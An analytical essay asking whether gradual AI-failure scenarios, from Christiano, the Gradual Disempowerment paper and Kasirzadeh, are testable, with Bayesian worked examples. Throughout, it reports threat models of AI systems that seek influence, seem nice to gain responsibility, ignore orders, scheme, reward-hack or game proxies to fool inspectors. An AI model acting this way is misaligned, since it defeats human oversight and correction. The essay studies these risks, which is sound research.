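# Are slow-failure AI stories testable, and do they describe anything new?

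## What are the slow-failure stories, and what do their critics object to?

Slow-failure stories describe how humanity could lose control to artificial intelligence (AI) through many small steps, with no sudden takeover. In the older picture, one extremely capable system catches its makers by surprise and overpowers everyone else. The usual illustration is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It gets rid of people because they might switch it off and because their bodies are raw material. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this older picture the decisive view. She points out that the philosopher Toby Ord includes a single decisive event in his definition of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

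Slow-failure stories don't make that assumption. In these stories, companies, governments and individuals adopt AI for ordinary reasons, and eventually people no longer decide what happens. The three most important accounts differ more than their shared label suggests.

### Two stories from 2019

The best-known account is *What failure looks like*, which Paul Christiano posted on the forum LessWrong on 17 March 2019. Christiano is an AI researcher who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method used to train ChatGPT in which people's judgements of a model's answers steer its behaviour. Each half of his post describes a different failure.

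The first half, the measured-goals story, begins with a voter called Bob. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try out many messages and keep whichever ones work. Somebody who wants to help Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice has no such method, because no quick signal shows whether Bob has reached the right answer. That job takes an understanding of Bob's situation and of what makes a society good. Christiano gives five pairs of this kind:

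| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them find out what is true |
| Reducing their feeling of uncertainty | Increasing their knowledge of the world |
| Raising their reported life satisfaction | Helping them live a good life |
| Reducing reported crimes | Preventing crime |
| Increasing their wealth on paper | Increasing their real control over resources |

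The entries on the left are proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for goals that are hard to measure. An exam mark, for example, is a proxy for what a pupil has learnt. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking the goal once someone makes it a target. If a call centre pays staff by the number of calls they finish in an hour, some will start hanging up on customers with difficult problems.

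Christiano's worry is, in effect, Goodhart's law with a much stronger optimizer. Organisations already find easy-to-measure goals easier to pursue. Machine learning, in which software improves by trial and error on data, lets them search an enormous range of strategies, which widens the gap between progress on easy-to-measure goals and progress on hard-to-measure ones. In his story, the proxies gradually stop matching what people wanted. Corporations still make profits, but mostly by manipulating consumers and capturing regulators. Police forces bring down complaints by hiding their failures and suppressing the complaints.

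People do notice, and for a while they cope by improving the proxies and banning the worst abuses. But as the system grows more complex, the repairs become too hard for unaided human reasoning, so people hand them to machines that also learn by trial and error against some measurable target. Any state that sharply slows this process falls behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile many people are getting richer, and educated observers disagree in good faith about whether anything is wrong, since the forces at work look a lot like corporate lobbying. Christiano thinks there may be no single moment when everyone agrees that things have gone badly wrong. People end up with no real ability to influence where society goes, an outcome he calls going out with a whimper.

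The second half, the influence-seeking story, starts from how developers train AI. They search over vast numbers of policies, or ways of behaving, and keep the ones that score well. A policy that seeks influence for its own sake would also score well, because doing what the trainers reward is a good way to gain influence, and the trainers can't tell from the score alone which sort of policy they have. Such a system is misaligned, which means it pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. A household robot that sweeps the mess under the sofa, because its training rewarded rooms that looked tidy, is misaligned in a small way. An influence-seeking robot would be worse, because it would tidy the room properly only as long as doing so kept it in the house.

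Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But training changes policies gradually, so developers might get a system that does roughly the right thing before influence-seeking becomes sophisticated enough to work. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default. He thinks it would be hard to remove, because giving more responsibility to systems that seem nice makes seeming nice the best strategy.

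This half ends abruptly. Influence-seeking systems behave well while good behaviour serves them, until society depends on automation so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack sets off a chain of failures, and afterwards people face powerful systems that they cannot remove. Christiano also allows for a quiet version, in which military leaders give an order and find that it is ignored. (Readers argued under the post about how violent the ending was meant to be, and in his replies to comments on *What failure looks like* he conceded a miscommunication.)

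His emphasis has since shifted. In his Hinton Lectures, which Christiano and Wiblin (2026) published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he sees a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing goals would control Earth as humans do now, and no person could stop them. The reversal is smaller than it sounds, because the 2019 post assumed that society would deploy AI fairly broadly before things went wrong. He wrote then that with fast enough progress he would expect something closer to the sudden version. The post should therefore be cited as a conditional forecast.

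### Gradual disempowerment

Christiano's second story requires AI systems that want influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control without any such systems. It applies the word "alignment" to institutions as well as AI, so an economy or a state is aligned to the degree that it satisfies what humans want. People keep institutions aligned partly through explicit means such as votes, strikes and boycotts. Alignment is also partly implicit, because institutions that depend on human work, consent and attention tend to serve people. For example, a factory owner in a small town might pay for the local clinic because he needs healthy workers, not because anyone voted for it. If he automates the factory, he loses his business reason for keeping the clinic open, even if he is as kind as before.

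The paper applies this to the economy first. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, and labour has received around 60% of GDP for over a century. So humans mostly produce things for other humans. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy a coffee because she has wages to spend and many strangers along the supply chain want to earn them. If AI does the work, the money stops flowing mainly to workers, and households lose the income that let them steer production through their purchases. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left the rest to people. A calculator does the arithmetic, for example, but somebody has to know which sum to do. The paper predicts that AI will be able to do both.

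Firms have strong reasons to go along with this. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* gives the example of a hammer manufacturer that learns robots can make hammers far faster than its line workers and AI agents can run the business side. An owner who keeps her staff must then compete with one who doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues add similar pressures. Firms can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers pay social contributions and follow safety rules for people but have few equivalent duties for AI. Workers and companies also stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, which speeds up the replacement.

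Culture comes next, in a broad sense that covers beliefs and customs as well as art. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, which limited the harm they could do, because communities that adopted a ruinous ideology tended to lose out to others. AI systems that write, pass on and consume culture remove that limit. They also speed up the production of new ideas, which leaves people less time to build up resistance to the bad ones. The paper's early example is "Sydney", the volatile persona that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Users posted its outbursts, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered later training data. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The paper acknowledges that the harm was small. The example is also a fairly weak illustration of culture spreading without people, since people did much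 of the copying.

The argument about the state is better supported. States need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and the argument draws on historians and political scientists who trace mass schooling and wider political rights partly to that need. Even a dictator needs guards, and guards can refuse an order. In rentier states, which live off oil and similar revenues more than taxes, rulers have less need to listen to their citizens. An AI-powered state could draw its revenue from AI profits, automate its police and army, and leave the drafting of laws to software. Rentier states are the closest observed case, but an imperfect one, because they still depend on human soldiers and officials.

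One reply is that people could use one institution to rein in another, for example by having the state tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. "Gradual Disempowerment" answers that this shifts the burden to the state, and citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Companies can also influence the institutions meant to restrain them, as the tobacco industry did when it spent decades using its money to shape policy and public attitudes.

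"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two end states. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but decide less and less, and growth figures hide the change. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people cannot meet their basic needs, which the paper argues could plausibly end in extinction. In both cases it expects something close to lock-in, a state that can no longer be reversed in practice, even if most people want to reverse it. A city that tore out its tram lines and spread out along its motorways is locked in on a small scale, because its homes and shops are now too far apart for trams to serve, even if most residents want them back. Disempowerment would be harder to reverse, because people would have lost the means to do it, such as their wages, their ability to strike and a government that depends on their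 taxes.

### Harms that add up to a collapse

Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, starts from the familiar social harms of AI, which many writers treat as separate from existential risk. Her accumulative hypothesis is that a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens society's resilience until some event triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which seem minor individually but not in total.

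Her illustration is a thought experiment set in 2040, in which several harms together cause a catastrophe that none would have caused alone. Deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into networked household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. (She does not offer that figure as a forecast.) Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets that were already unstable crash, people who no longer trust any source of news riot, and governments too busy with their own crises to cooperate drift into war.

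### Where the accounts part ways

The accounts differ on whether AI has to be misaligned. The influence-seeking story plainly requires it. The measured-goals story requires a milder form, in which systems pursue the target people gave them, but that target poorly captures what those people wanted. Christiano presents both as the result of failing at "intent alignment", roughly the task of building AI that tries to do what its users want. Kulveit and colleagues' account doesn't require misaligned AI, because they say institutions can drift away from human interests even while each AI system follows its instructions correctly. Kasirzadeh's scenario doesn't require it either, since much of the damage comes from people who use AI to defraud, spy on or deceive others. So if developers learnt how to build AI that reliably does what its users intend, Christiano's stories would be much weaker, but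 the other two accounts would be little affected.

The stories also end differently. The measured-goals story ends with a working, perhaps wealthy society that people cannot steer. In the influence-seeking story, AI systems end up with power that nobody can take back. Gradual disempowerment leaves institutions running smoothly, but for purposes that have little to do with people. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the institutions have collapsed and neither humans nor machines win. In her scenario and the influence-seeking story, only the build-up is slow, and the end is fast and plainly visible.

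Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, a recent essay about market competition taking control away from humans, leaves open whether a small group would hold extraordinary power or everyone would lose power together.

### The objections

Critics make three main objections. The first is that the stories are untestable because they are so loose that almost any course of events fits them. Kasirzadeh lists a related objection to her own account, that nobody could track or predict such a process. The second is that the stories describe nothing new, since profit-seeking companies and self-serving bureaucracies behaved this way long before AI. Christiano himself says that none of his concerns is new. The third is that the stories underestimate people's ability to notice harm and adapt to new technology. Kulveit and colleagues anticipated this objection when they asked why humans wouldn't see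 what was happening and coordinate to stop it.

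## Are the stories too vague to test?

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. An engineer who says a bridge will collapse within ten years has made a falsifiable claim. If she says only that the bridge will cause trouble someday, no number of years without trouble can prove her wrong. Critics think slow-failure stories are unfalsifiable in the same way.

A story can be vague about what the world looks like once things have gone wrong, about the mechanism and so where to look for the cause, or about the date or level of AI capability at which signs should start to appear. Later clarifications filled some of these gaps much better than others.

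### The end state

People who found the measured-goals story convincing disagreed about what happens in it. In comments on *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a 2019 LessWrong post by the pseudonymous user Grue_Slinky, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah wrote that he usually imagined a world in which everyone alive leads a great life but has little control over the future. Day-to-day life in that world is better than ours, but people have lost the chance to decide what humanity does with the rest of the universe, which Shah counted as more than 99% of the future's potential value. He had once described this picture to about six people, all at least interested in AI safety, and none of them shared it. They imagined day-to-day life being worse than today's and still found the story convincing.

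The same name covered two forecasts. If surveys over the next twenty years find people healthier, richer and more content, that would fit Shah's forecast but count against the one the other six made.

Christiano's own comments support Shah up to a point. He wrote that AI would probably still increase people's absolute wealth, and that the harm lay in losing their share of influence over the future. But he didn't expect the comfortable period to last. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman complained that the wording led readers to think no robot armies were involved, and cited a Vox article whose writer had thought so. Christiano replied that in the measured-goals half, AI killing people wasn't a short-term concern, because developers could probably train AI to avoid it. For example, they could reward actions that lead to videos people rate as acceptable, and the videos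 would still look fine after things had gone wrong. He agreed, though, that a robot takeover would follow, perhaps about a year later.

In a later discussion on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Christiano called it an error that his post left out what happens after the singularity, a period of explosive growth driven by AI. He had skipped it because all the high-stakes decisions would be over by then. One participant replied that the omission had been part of the confusion. Shah and his six acquaintances may have been filling in a part of the story that Christiano never wrote.

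Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, tried to list the possible endings and found four. In the worst, AI systems become so much more powerful than people that humanity slowly dies out, much as some insects do today. In a milder one, AI has cured disease and ageing, but people have no real freedom and spend their lives in addictive virtual realities. The other two are better than the present. People either keep some influence over the future, as one force among many, or live well with the help of AI whose proxies they corrected along the way.

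Clarke thought Christiano meant the ending in which people keep some influence, but couldn't see why it was the most likely. Precedents didn't settle the matter either. CompStat, a system that US police departments use to track crime, led officers to misreport offences and may have made cities less safe. Pressure to publish also pushes academics towards a proxy, but Clarke thought it might do more good than harm.

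Christiano's replies, scattered through several comment threads, clear up most of what he meant. It is still unclear how bad life would be under badly chosen proxies. Kulveit and colleagues leave the ending open on purpose, allowing for both relative and absolute disempowerment.

### The mechanism

Besides objecting on grounds of historical precedent and missing evidence, Grue_Slinky asked why Christiano had singled out ease of measurement among the limits of machine learning. Deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind today's AI, also needed huge labelled datasets and was weak at working out cause and effect. Any of these limits could produce lopsided progress. For instance, economists can easily measure a country's GDP, but a few hundred data points are too few to train a neural network. AI might therefore improve faster on the behaviour of individual firms and shoppers than on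 whole economies, and someone could base a catastrophe story on that gap instead.

Shah replied that he expected deep learning to overcome the other limits eventually. He thought large labelled datasets would matter less with improvements in self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled data. He also expected models to learn to do what people mean rather than what they measure, but he thought this advance was the most likely to fail. His reply makes the story more precise, because the story now depends on measurement remaining a limit after the others are overcome. Language models have since learnt mostly from unlabelled text, which fits what Shah expected about data. But he gave little reason for thinking that measurement would be the hardest problem.

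In a comment on *What failure looks like*, Tobias Baumann raised a related doubt. He wrote that a general intelligence should be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure, so the problem might be specific to current methods and not apply to advanced AI. Christiano largely agreed. He was describing machine learning as developers practise it, which he summed up as "try a bunch of things and do more of what works". His argument wouldn't apply if developers found a different way to build AI.

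Even careful readers mistook which systems Christiano had in mind. One Alignment Forum essayist took the story to be about narrow AI, trained on simple metrics and unable to plan like an agent, which companies adopt because their competitors do. He objected that such software couldn't do what the story describes, because hiding police failures from every survey and journalist would take general reasoning and plans that stretch over years. He argued that a system capable of that should also be able to follow a vague instruction, as people can. Christiano replied that he hadn't meant to distinguish narrow systems from general ones, and the essayist added a note saying that he no longer fully endorsed his section on the story.

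A better version of his objection remained, though. If AI systems understand the world so well, why would they pursue the measurable stand-in? Christiano answered that the developers are the ones doing the trial and error. A system may understand exactly what it is doing, but developers choose between systems by results they can check, so they can't select for good results that nobody can check.

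The argument then narrowed to how a system trained on short tasks would behave on long ones. For example, an AI might learn from thousands of one-day jobs, each marked by a person, and then have to run a school for ten years. The essayist expected it to carry over the habit of following instructions. Christiano thought it could just as naturally carry over the habit of doing whatever the person marking it would rate highly. The two habits nearly always lead to the same behaviour in a one-day job, but over ten years the AI with the second habit might spend its effort on making the school look good to inspectors.

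Christiano called such questions wide open and empirical, and researchers can study them by training systems on short tasks and testing them on longer ones. But he also pointed out that a system that generalises badly in the way he feared would still produce behaviour that looks good over long periods, so an ordinary test wouldn't expose it. Experimenters could partly avoid this problem by choosing tasks where they know the true outcome but the people rating the system don't. The mechanism is therefore much clearer than it was in 2019, and researchers can test part of it by experiment. Christiano conceded in the same discussion that his original story was probably unrealistic in several ways.

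The stories also left unclear why people couldn't replace the bad proxies once they noticed the harm. Clarke listed five mechanisms that could prevent it, ranging from short-term incentives to resistance by the AI systems themselves. Another commenter argued that none of the five would make the catastrophe permanent unless the AI systems sought power. Christiano took much the same view in a clarification that a reader copied into the comments on *What failure looks like*. He wrote that he counted the catastrophic versions of the measured-goals story as a kind of misaligned power-seeking, and that power-seeking was the main way the problem would become locked in.

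On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said that if people delegate their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, they will have no other way of getting it done, and the employees could stop them if they tried to reverse course. Nearly everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI that didn't want the change. This makes the mechanism clearer but the measured-goals story less distinctive. A police force that games its crime figures is doing what the story describes, but on Christiano's later account that alone doesn't lead to catastrophe.

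The influence-seeking half was vague in another way. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, reread the post after about a year, expecting examples he could quote, but found it "all very vague". He couldn't tell what the systems would be doing in the chain of failures at the end, or which shocks people could recover from. He also couldn't tell whether AI would have to control armies or only basic infrastructure, or how closely the systems would have to cooperate to stop people from switching them off one at a time. He lowered his estimate of how likely the scenario was.

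Christiano had already defended the vagueness in the original post, where he wrote that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be very unlikely. The arithmetic is right, since a story with ten independent steps, each 80% likely, has only about an 11% chance of coming true in full. But leaving out steps to make a story more probable also makes it rule out fewer outcomes. Ngo was mostly asking for the conditions under which a failure becomes permanent, which Christiano could have stated without predicting the sequence of events.

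Cooperation between the systems was one such condition. Ngo argued that the most influential AI systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe and would police one another. He pointed out that every world leader could launch a coup tomorrow, but that doesn't make it likely. Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that strong coordination might be unnecessary, since many Chinese commanders became warlords around the same time in the early twentieth century. Ngo still thought the outcome depended on unsettled details, such as whether attack is easier than defence and what proportion of powerful systems are mostly aligned. Those questions remain open, but they are now specific enough to study.

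### Who ends up in charge?

Kulveit and colleagues leave a different gap. Their account doesn't require any AI system to want power, which raises the question of who holds power at the end, if not the people who own the machines. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, raised this question in a 2025 comment on their paper, and one of its co-authors replied. Roger agreed that society probably serves human interests partly because it depends on human work, but he thought AI was more likely to lead to power concentration, in which a small group gains control at the expense of everyone else, or to a takeover by plainly misaligned AI. He listed three conditions that he expected to hold, and argued that complete disempowerment was hard to picture as long as they did.

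One condition is that AI systems don't lie outrageously or tamper with measurements. Roger wasn't sure this would hold. For systems able to replace people, he put the chance of scheming, in which an AI secretly works against its developers, at perhaps 20%, and the chance of serious lying without scheming at perhaps 10%. But he thought society would forbid such behaviour and AI "police" could keep it fairly rare. The co-author agreed that this was probably achievable but didn't think the argument depended on it. Much of the harm from mass manipulation comes from ruthless optimisation and doesn't require outright lies. An advertiser who tests enough true statements can find some that mislead millions of people.

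Roger also assumed that no powerful society would give AI systems strong rights, especially property rights, before it was fairly confident that they shared human values. AI might run companies, but people would own the profits. The co-author agreed about the law but expected competition to push people to let AI make decisions, and thought they would struggle to oversee the results. The co-author expected this condition to matter most and to start breaking down first.

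Roger's remaining condition was that no global war breaks out that could destroy humanity and still seem worth fighting. He admitted that this condition might assume his conclusion. The co-author also accepted the condition, and added that even the prospect of war could create bad incentives.

The co-author could imagine serious disempowerment even if none of the three conditions fully broke down, because competition as a whole would cause much of the economic harm. A chief executive who sees her company doing something harmful to keep up with its rivals can close the department, but the rivals will carry on. Roger wasn't persuaded. He conceded that few shareholders follow what their companies do, but said that companies mostly serve them anyway and that AI-run companies could do the same. He asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why no politician would win by pointing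 out that everyone was starving while the economy built gold statues for AI gods.

Roger wanted a "simple caricature scenario" in which every step is plausible and power ends up with AI systems whose values no human shares, while the remaining people slowly starve. He called this an existence proof, the mathematical term for showing that at least one example of something exists. Kulveit and colleagues don't need to show this much, because nobody starves in the relative disempowerment they describe. But Roger's question applies to that version too, since the owners of a rich economy would presumably still have some say in it. A worked example would show which of his conditions has to fail, and observers need to know that before they can watch for it. It wouldn't show that the thesis is true.

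The exchange did produce one such prediction. If the co-author is right, people will lose control of decisions in practice while keeping it in law, and this will start before AI lies get out of hand or a global war breaks out. The words "in practice" make this hard to test. A loan officer who approves everything the software recommends may or may not still be using her judgement, and the co-author gave no way to tell.

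Roger also tested his opponents' view against the present. In a reply to another commenter, he said he had tried to use the view to predict today's world and got the wrong answer. If people coordinate as badly as the view implies, why is there so much prosperity now? He allowed that he might be missing part of the view. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that institutions still need people today. But then their thesis predicts little out of the ordinary until that need falls, and the question becomes when it will fall.

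### The date

Grue_Slinky had already asked how capable AI would have to be before the measured-goals story became noticeable. Shah was fairly sure that the story applied only once AI was responsible for a very large part of the economy, which he imagined as more than 90%. No economy is close to that, so by Shah's standard the lack of a catastrophe so far is no evidence against the story. But he also counted existing worries about unfair algorithms as evidence for it, and if small troubles before the threshold count for the story, their absence should count against it.

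In comments on *What failure looks like*, Christiano said he expected AI capable of catastrophe to arrive only shortly before the singularity. He called the half of the story about measured goals misleading about timing, because the whole period could seem brief to an onlooker. If there is a Dyson sphere (a shell of solar collectors around the sun) in 2050, he wrote, it isn't clear that anyone will care what happened in 2048 and 2049. So "slow" may describe the number of steps in his story better than the number of years, and observers might get only a year or two of clear signs.

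Christiano was also describing only the cases in which people fail to solve the alignment problem. His median expectation in 2019 was that they would solve it well enough to avoid catastrophe, so a good outcome would fit his overall view. A sudden takeover wouldn't clearly contradict him either, given his caveat about fast progress. His story does rule out a future in which people hand most decisions to badly aligned AI, progress is only gradual, and people stay in control anyway, but nobody can check that claim until the handover has happened.

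His 2026 warning of a high risk of takeover within three years is easier to check. If 2029 passes without a takeover, the warning will look worse, though how much worse depends on how high a risk he meant. The gradual disempowerment thesis predicts a direction of change, but not how far institutions' need for people has to fall before the effect shows, so two people who both accept it could disagree by decades about when to expect the first clear signs.

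## Can a prediction be tested if its early signs look like ordinary trouble?

The early signs people usually cite for slow failure, such as falling trust in institutions or officials who game their targets, also appear in places where nothing worse follows, so they do little to make up for the lack of a predicted date. Dam inspectors have the same difficulty. Nearly every earth dam leaks a little, so a damp patch is weak evidence of a problem. Muddy water is much more worrying because it means the leak is carrying soil out of the dam.

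### Popper's rule

The philosopher Karl Popper's lecture *Science* (1957) is the classic account of what makes a theory testable. In 1919, when Popper was a student in Vienna, his friends admired Marx, Freud and the psychologist Alfred Adler because their theories seemed to explain everything. He once described a child's case to Adler, who immediately attributed it to feelings of inferiority without having seen the child.

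Popper imagined a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who dies trying to save the child. A Freudian could say that the first man suffered from repression and that the second had overcome it. An Adlerian could say that both men felt inferior, and that the first needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper concluded that no behaviour could count against either theory.

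Einstein's theory implied that the sun bends starlight, so stars close to the sun should appear slightly out of place during an eclipse. If astronomers had found no shift in 1919, that would have been strong evidence against the theory. Popper concluded that a good theory rules out some outcomes, and that a successful prediction supports a theory only if it was risky, meaning that people who didn't know the theory would have expected something else. "Trust in institutions will fall" isn't risky in this sense, since many people who have never heard of slow-failure stories expect the same.

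The philosopher Imre Lakatos, among others, thought falsifiability was too strict a test for single claims. A claim yields predictions only when combined with other assumptions, so when a prediction fails, one of those assumptions may be wrong. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path astronomers had calculated using Newton's law of gravity. They kept the law, guessed an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, worked out where it should be, and in 1846 found Neptune close to that spot. When Mercury strayed too, astronomers looked for another unknown planet, but there wasn't one. This time Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's explained the orbit.

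Lakatos therefore judged a whole line of research over time. Researchers may protect their central idea from a failed prediction if their repairs lead to new predictions that come true. He called the research degenerating if the repairs only explain away the latest failure. The measured-goals story would be degenerating if AI passed Shah's threshold of 90% of the economy, people stayed in control, and the story's defenders moved the threshold to 99%.

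### How much does an observation count?

Another approach is to estimate how much each observation should change someone's mind, rather than look for a decisive refutation. This depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. When one of Popper's risky predictions comes true, the ratio is high, because the prediction would probably have failed if the theory were false.

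Suppose a reader gives a slow-failure story a 10% chance of being true, then learns that trust in institutions has fallen. She thinks this was 90% likely if the story is true, but also 70% likely if it is false, since scandals and recessions lower trust too. In 1,000 worlds like hers, the story is true in 100, and trust falls in 90 of those. It is false in the other 900, and trust falls in 630 of those. The story is therefore true in 90 of the 720 worlds where trust falls, so although the news fits the story very well, it raises her estimate only from 10% to 12.5%.

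A more distinctive sign would change the reader's estimate much more. For example, several elected governments might try to withdraw an unpopular AI system from public services, with the support of most voters, and all fail. She thinks this is 50% likely if the story is true and 5% likely if it is false. It would happen in 50 of the worlds where the story is true and 45 of those where it is false, so seeing it would raise her estimate to about 53%. If it doesn't happen, her estimate falls to about 5.5%.

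| What the reader sees | Chance if the story is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Her estimate moves from 10% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust falls | 90% | 70% | 1.3 | 12.5% |
| Trust doesn't fall | 10% | 30% | 0.33 | 3.6% |
| The distinctive sign appears | 50% | 5% | 10 | 53% |
| The distinctive sign doesn't appear | 50% | 95% | 0.53 | 5.5% |

With these invented numbers, her estimate drops to 3.6% if trust doesn't fall, which is lower than it would go if the distinctive sign failed to appear. If the story makes ordinary trouble 90% likely, the absence of that trouble is fairly strong evidence against the story, though its presence is only weak evidence for it. Defenders who cite falling trust therefore have to accept that rising trust would count against the story.

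Many weak signs can add up if they are independent. Ten independent signs as weak as falling trust would raise the reader's estimate from 10% to about 58%. But lower turnout, angrier politics and falling trust might all come from the same recession, in which case they would count as something closer to one sign than three.

A missing sign is also weaker evidence against the story if it isn't due yet. Suppose the reader thinks the distinctive sign had only a 10% chance of appearing by now if the story is true, and a 1% chance if it is false. Its absence then lowers her estimate that the story is true only from 10% to about 9.2%. A story without dates is therefore hard to test, because its defenders can always say that the telling signs are still to come.

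### When every outcome fits

A claim is self-sealing if its holders can read every outcome as support. Slow-failure stories are especially prone to this. If figures for crime, debt and loneliness get worse, a believer can say that the decline is under way. If they improve, she can say that only the measured things are improving, like the complaint figures in Christiano's police example. If they hardly move and nobody complains, she can say that people haven't noticed yet. Any of these readings could be correct, but the three outcomes can't all count as support for the story.

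Worsening figures, improving figures and a quiet year cannot all be evidence for the story. The chances of these three outcomes must add up to 100% whether the story is true or false, so if the story makes one more likely, it must make at least one other less likely. The reader might give them chances of 50%, 30% and 20% if the story is true, and 30%, 40% and 30% if it is false. Worsening figures would then raise her estimate that the story is true from 10% to about 16%, while improving figures would lower it to about 8% and a quiet year to about 7%. She may still suspect that the improving figures are misleading, but she should believe the story slightly less than before. If she knew in advance that any outcome would make her more confident, she should already be more confident.

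The claim that only the measured things are improving can be useful if believers test it, because it implies that an independent check would find no real improvement. If police figures show fewer robberies, researchers can ask a sample of residents whether anyone has robbed them. If the survey shows robberies rising, the police figures are misleading, as the story predicts. If the survey also shows a fall, that counts against the story. A believer who then says, without evidence, that somebody must have rigged the survey too has made her view untestable.

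Critics of slow-failure stories can also make their view untestable by attributing every harm to the usual early problems of a new technology and every recovery to human adaptability.

### The charge from Mechanize

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accused people who predict AI catastrophe of making untestable claims. They founded Mechanize, a company whose business is automating work, and they acknowledge at the start of the essay that critics say the company's work will destroy the world. They have an obvious interest in rejecting such predictions, though that doesn't make their argument wrong.

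Barnett and his co-authors were responding to a prediction of sudden catastrophe in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that AI trained by anything like present methods will end up with preferences very different from ours, and will kill everyone once it is powerful enough. The essay doesn't discuss Christiano's stories or gradual disempowerment, so it doesn't directly answer either.

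Critics complain that Yudkowsky and Soares have a theory about how training works but make no testable predictions about present systems. The critics call a theory that is only about future superintelligent AI "functionally unfalsifiable". Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly chatbots are weak evidence, because companies repeatedly trained them to seem friendly.

Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. He might be planning to poison everyone, but the idea is implausible without specific evidence. The comparison is persuasive because people have long experience of coworkers, almost none of whom are poisoners, but nobody has comparable experience of AI systems more capable than people.

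The essay calls the theory untestable, but also says it would most naturally predict AI systems plotting to kill everyone, which people rarely, if ever, catch them doing. If the theory does predict this, it is testable and the evidence so far counts against it. S.K., a LessWrong user who answered the essay paragraph by paragraph, replied that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so a model would gain nothing by trying. On that view, an absence of plots is likely whether or not the theory is true, so observing it has a likelihood ratio close to one.

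The two sides also read the same incident in opposite ways. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares cited this as evidence that AI systems have alien drives. Barnett and his co-authors called it distinctly human behaviour, since Hitler was a person. S.K. called it alien, because almost no ordinary person would start playing Hitler in response to a badly worded instruction. Neither side had said beforehand which misbehaviour would count as human and which as alien, so the incident couldn't settle the disagreement.

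Critics say Yudkowsky and Soares predict too little about the years before the catastrophe. Slow-failure stories predict plenty, but much of it would probably happen even if the stories were wrong. Otherwise, the slow stories do better by the essay's standards. The essay predicts a long middle period in which AI systems can resist control in some situations and not others, much as Microsoft can today. It predicts that developers will use that time to find and fix problems, as they did between the early GPT models and GPT-5. The slow stories cover this same period. They accept that people will notice and patch problems, but predict that the patches will eventually stop working.

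Barnett and his co-authors also write that the most plausible future risks are those with precedents in existing systems, such as sycophancy, where a model flatters its users, and reward hacking, where it scores well without doing the job. In both cases the system pursues a poor proxy, which is how the measured-goals story begins.

But these precedents are old. A commenter on Barnett and colleagues' Effective Altruism Forum essay argued that Yudkowsky deserves no special credit for predicting such behaviour, citing a 1998 paper, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. The researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. Christiano deserves no special credit either, since he wrote more than twenty years after that paper. Like falling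 trust in the worked example, another case of reward hacking does little to test the story, because people who reject the story expect it too.

### Does being hard to check count against a claim?

Popper thought an untestable theory could still be true. He believed that Freud and Adler had seen some things correctly, and that their ideas might one day become part of a testable psychology. The claim that people will gradually lose control to AI is hard to check in advance, but so is the claim that people will keep control of AI for good. Being hard to check can't make both claims less likely, because one of them must be true if AI spreads as both sides expect and no sudden takeover comes first.

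Other commenters on the Forum argued that logical reasoning is also evidence, so it is unfair to dismiss an argument about future AI for lacking data. They have a point, but a conclusion can only be as secure as its premises. The slow stories rest mostly on claims about how companies, voters and governments behave, and observers can check some of those claims now.

A claim may be testable through its parts. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) illustrates this with a rocket. Alice says her rocket will land on the Moon. Bob says it will miss, because it is pointed at where the Moon is now, the Moon will move, and the rocket is too slow to arrive before it does. They can examine Bob's argument without a perfect model of spaceflight, but their model must at least let the Moon move.

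The gradual disempowerment thesis splits into four steps in a similar way. AI would have to take over most of the work that people do, institutions that needed people less would have to serve them less, competition would have to stop people from reversing the change, and the loss would have to become permanent. If a reader gives each step a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the whole thesis has a chance of about 24%. Research that raised one step to 95% would raise the whole only to about 33%, while research that cut one step to 10% would lower it to about 3%. So evidence against one step can make the thesis much less likely, but confirming one step gives it only modest support.

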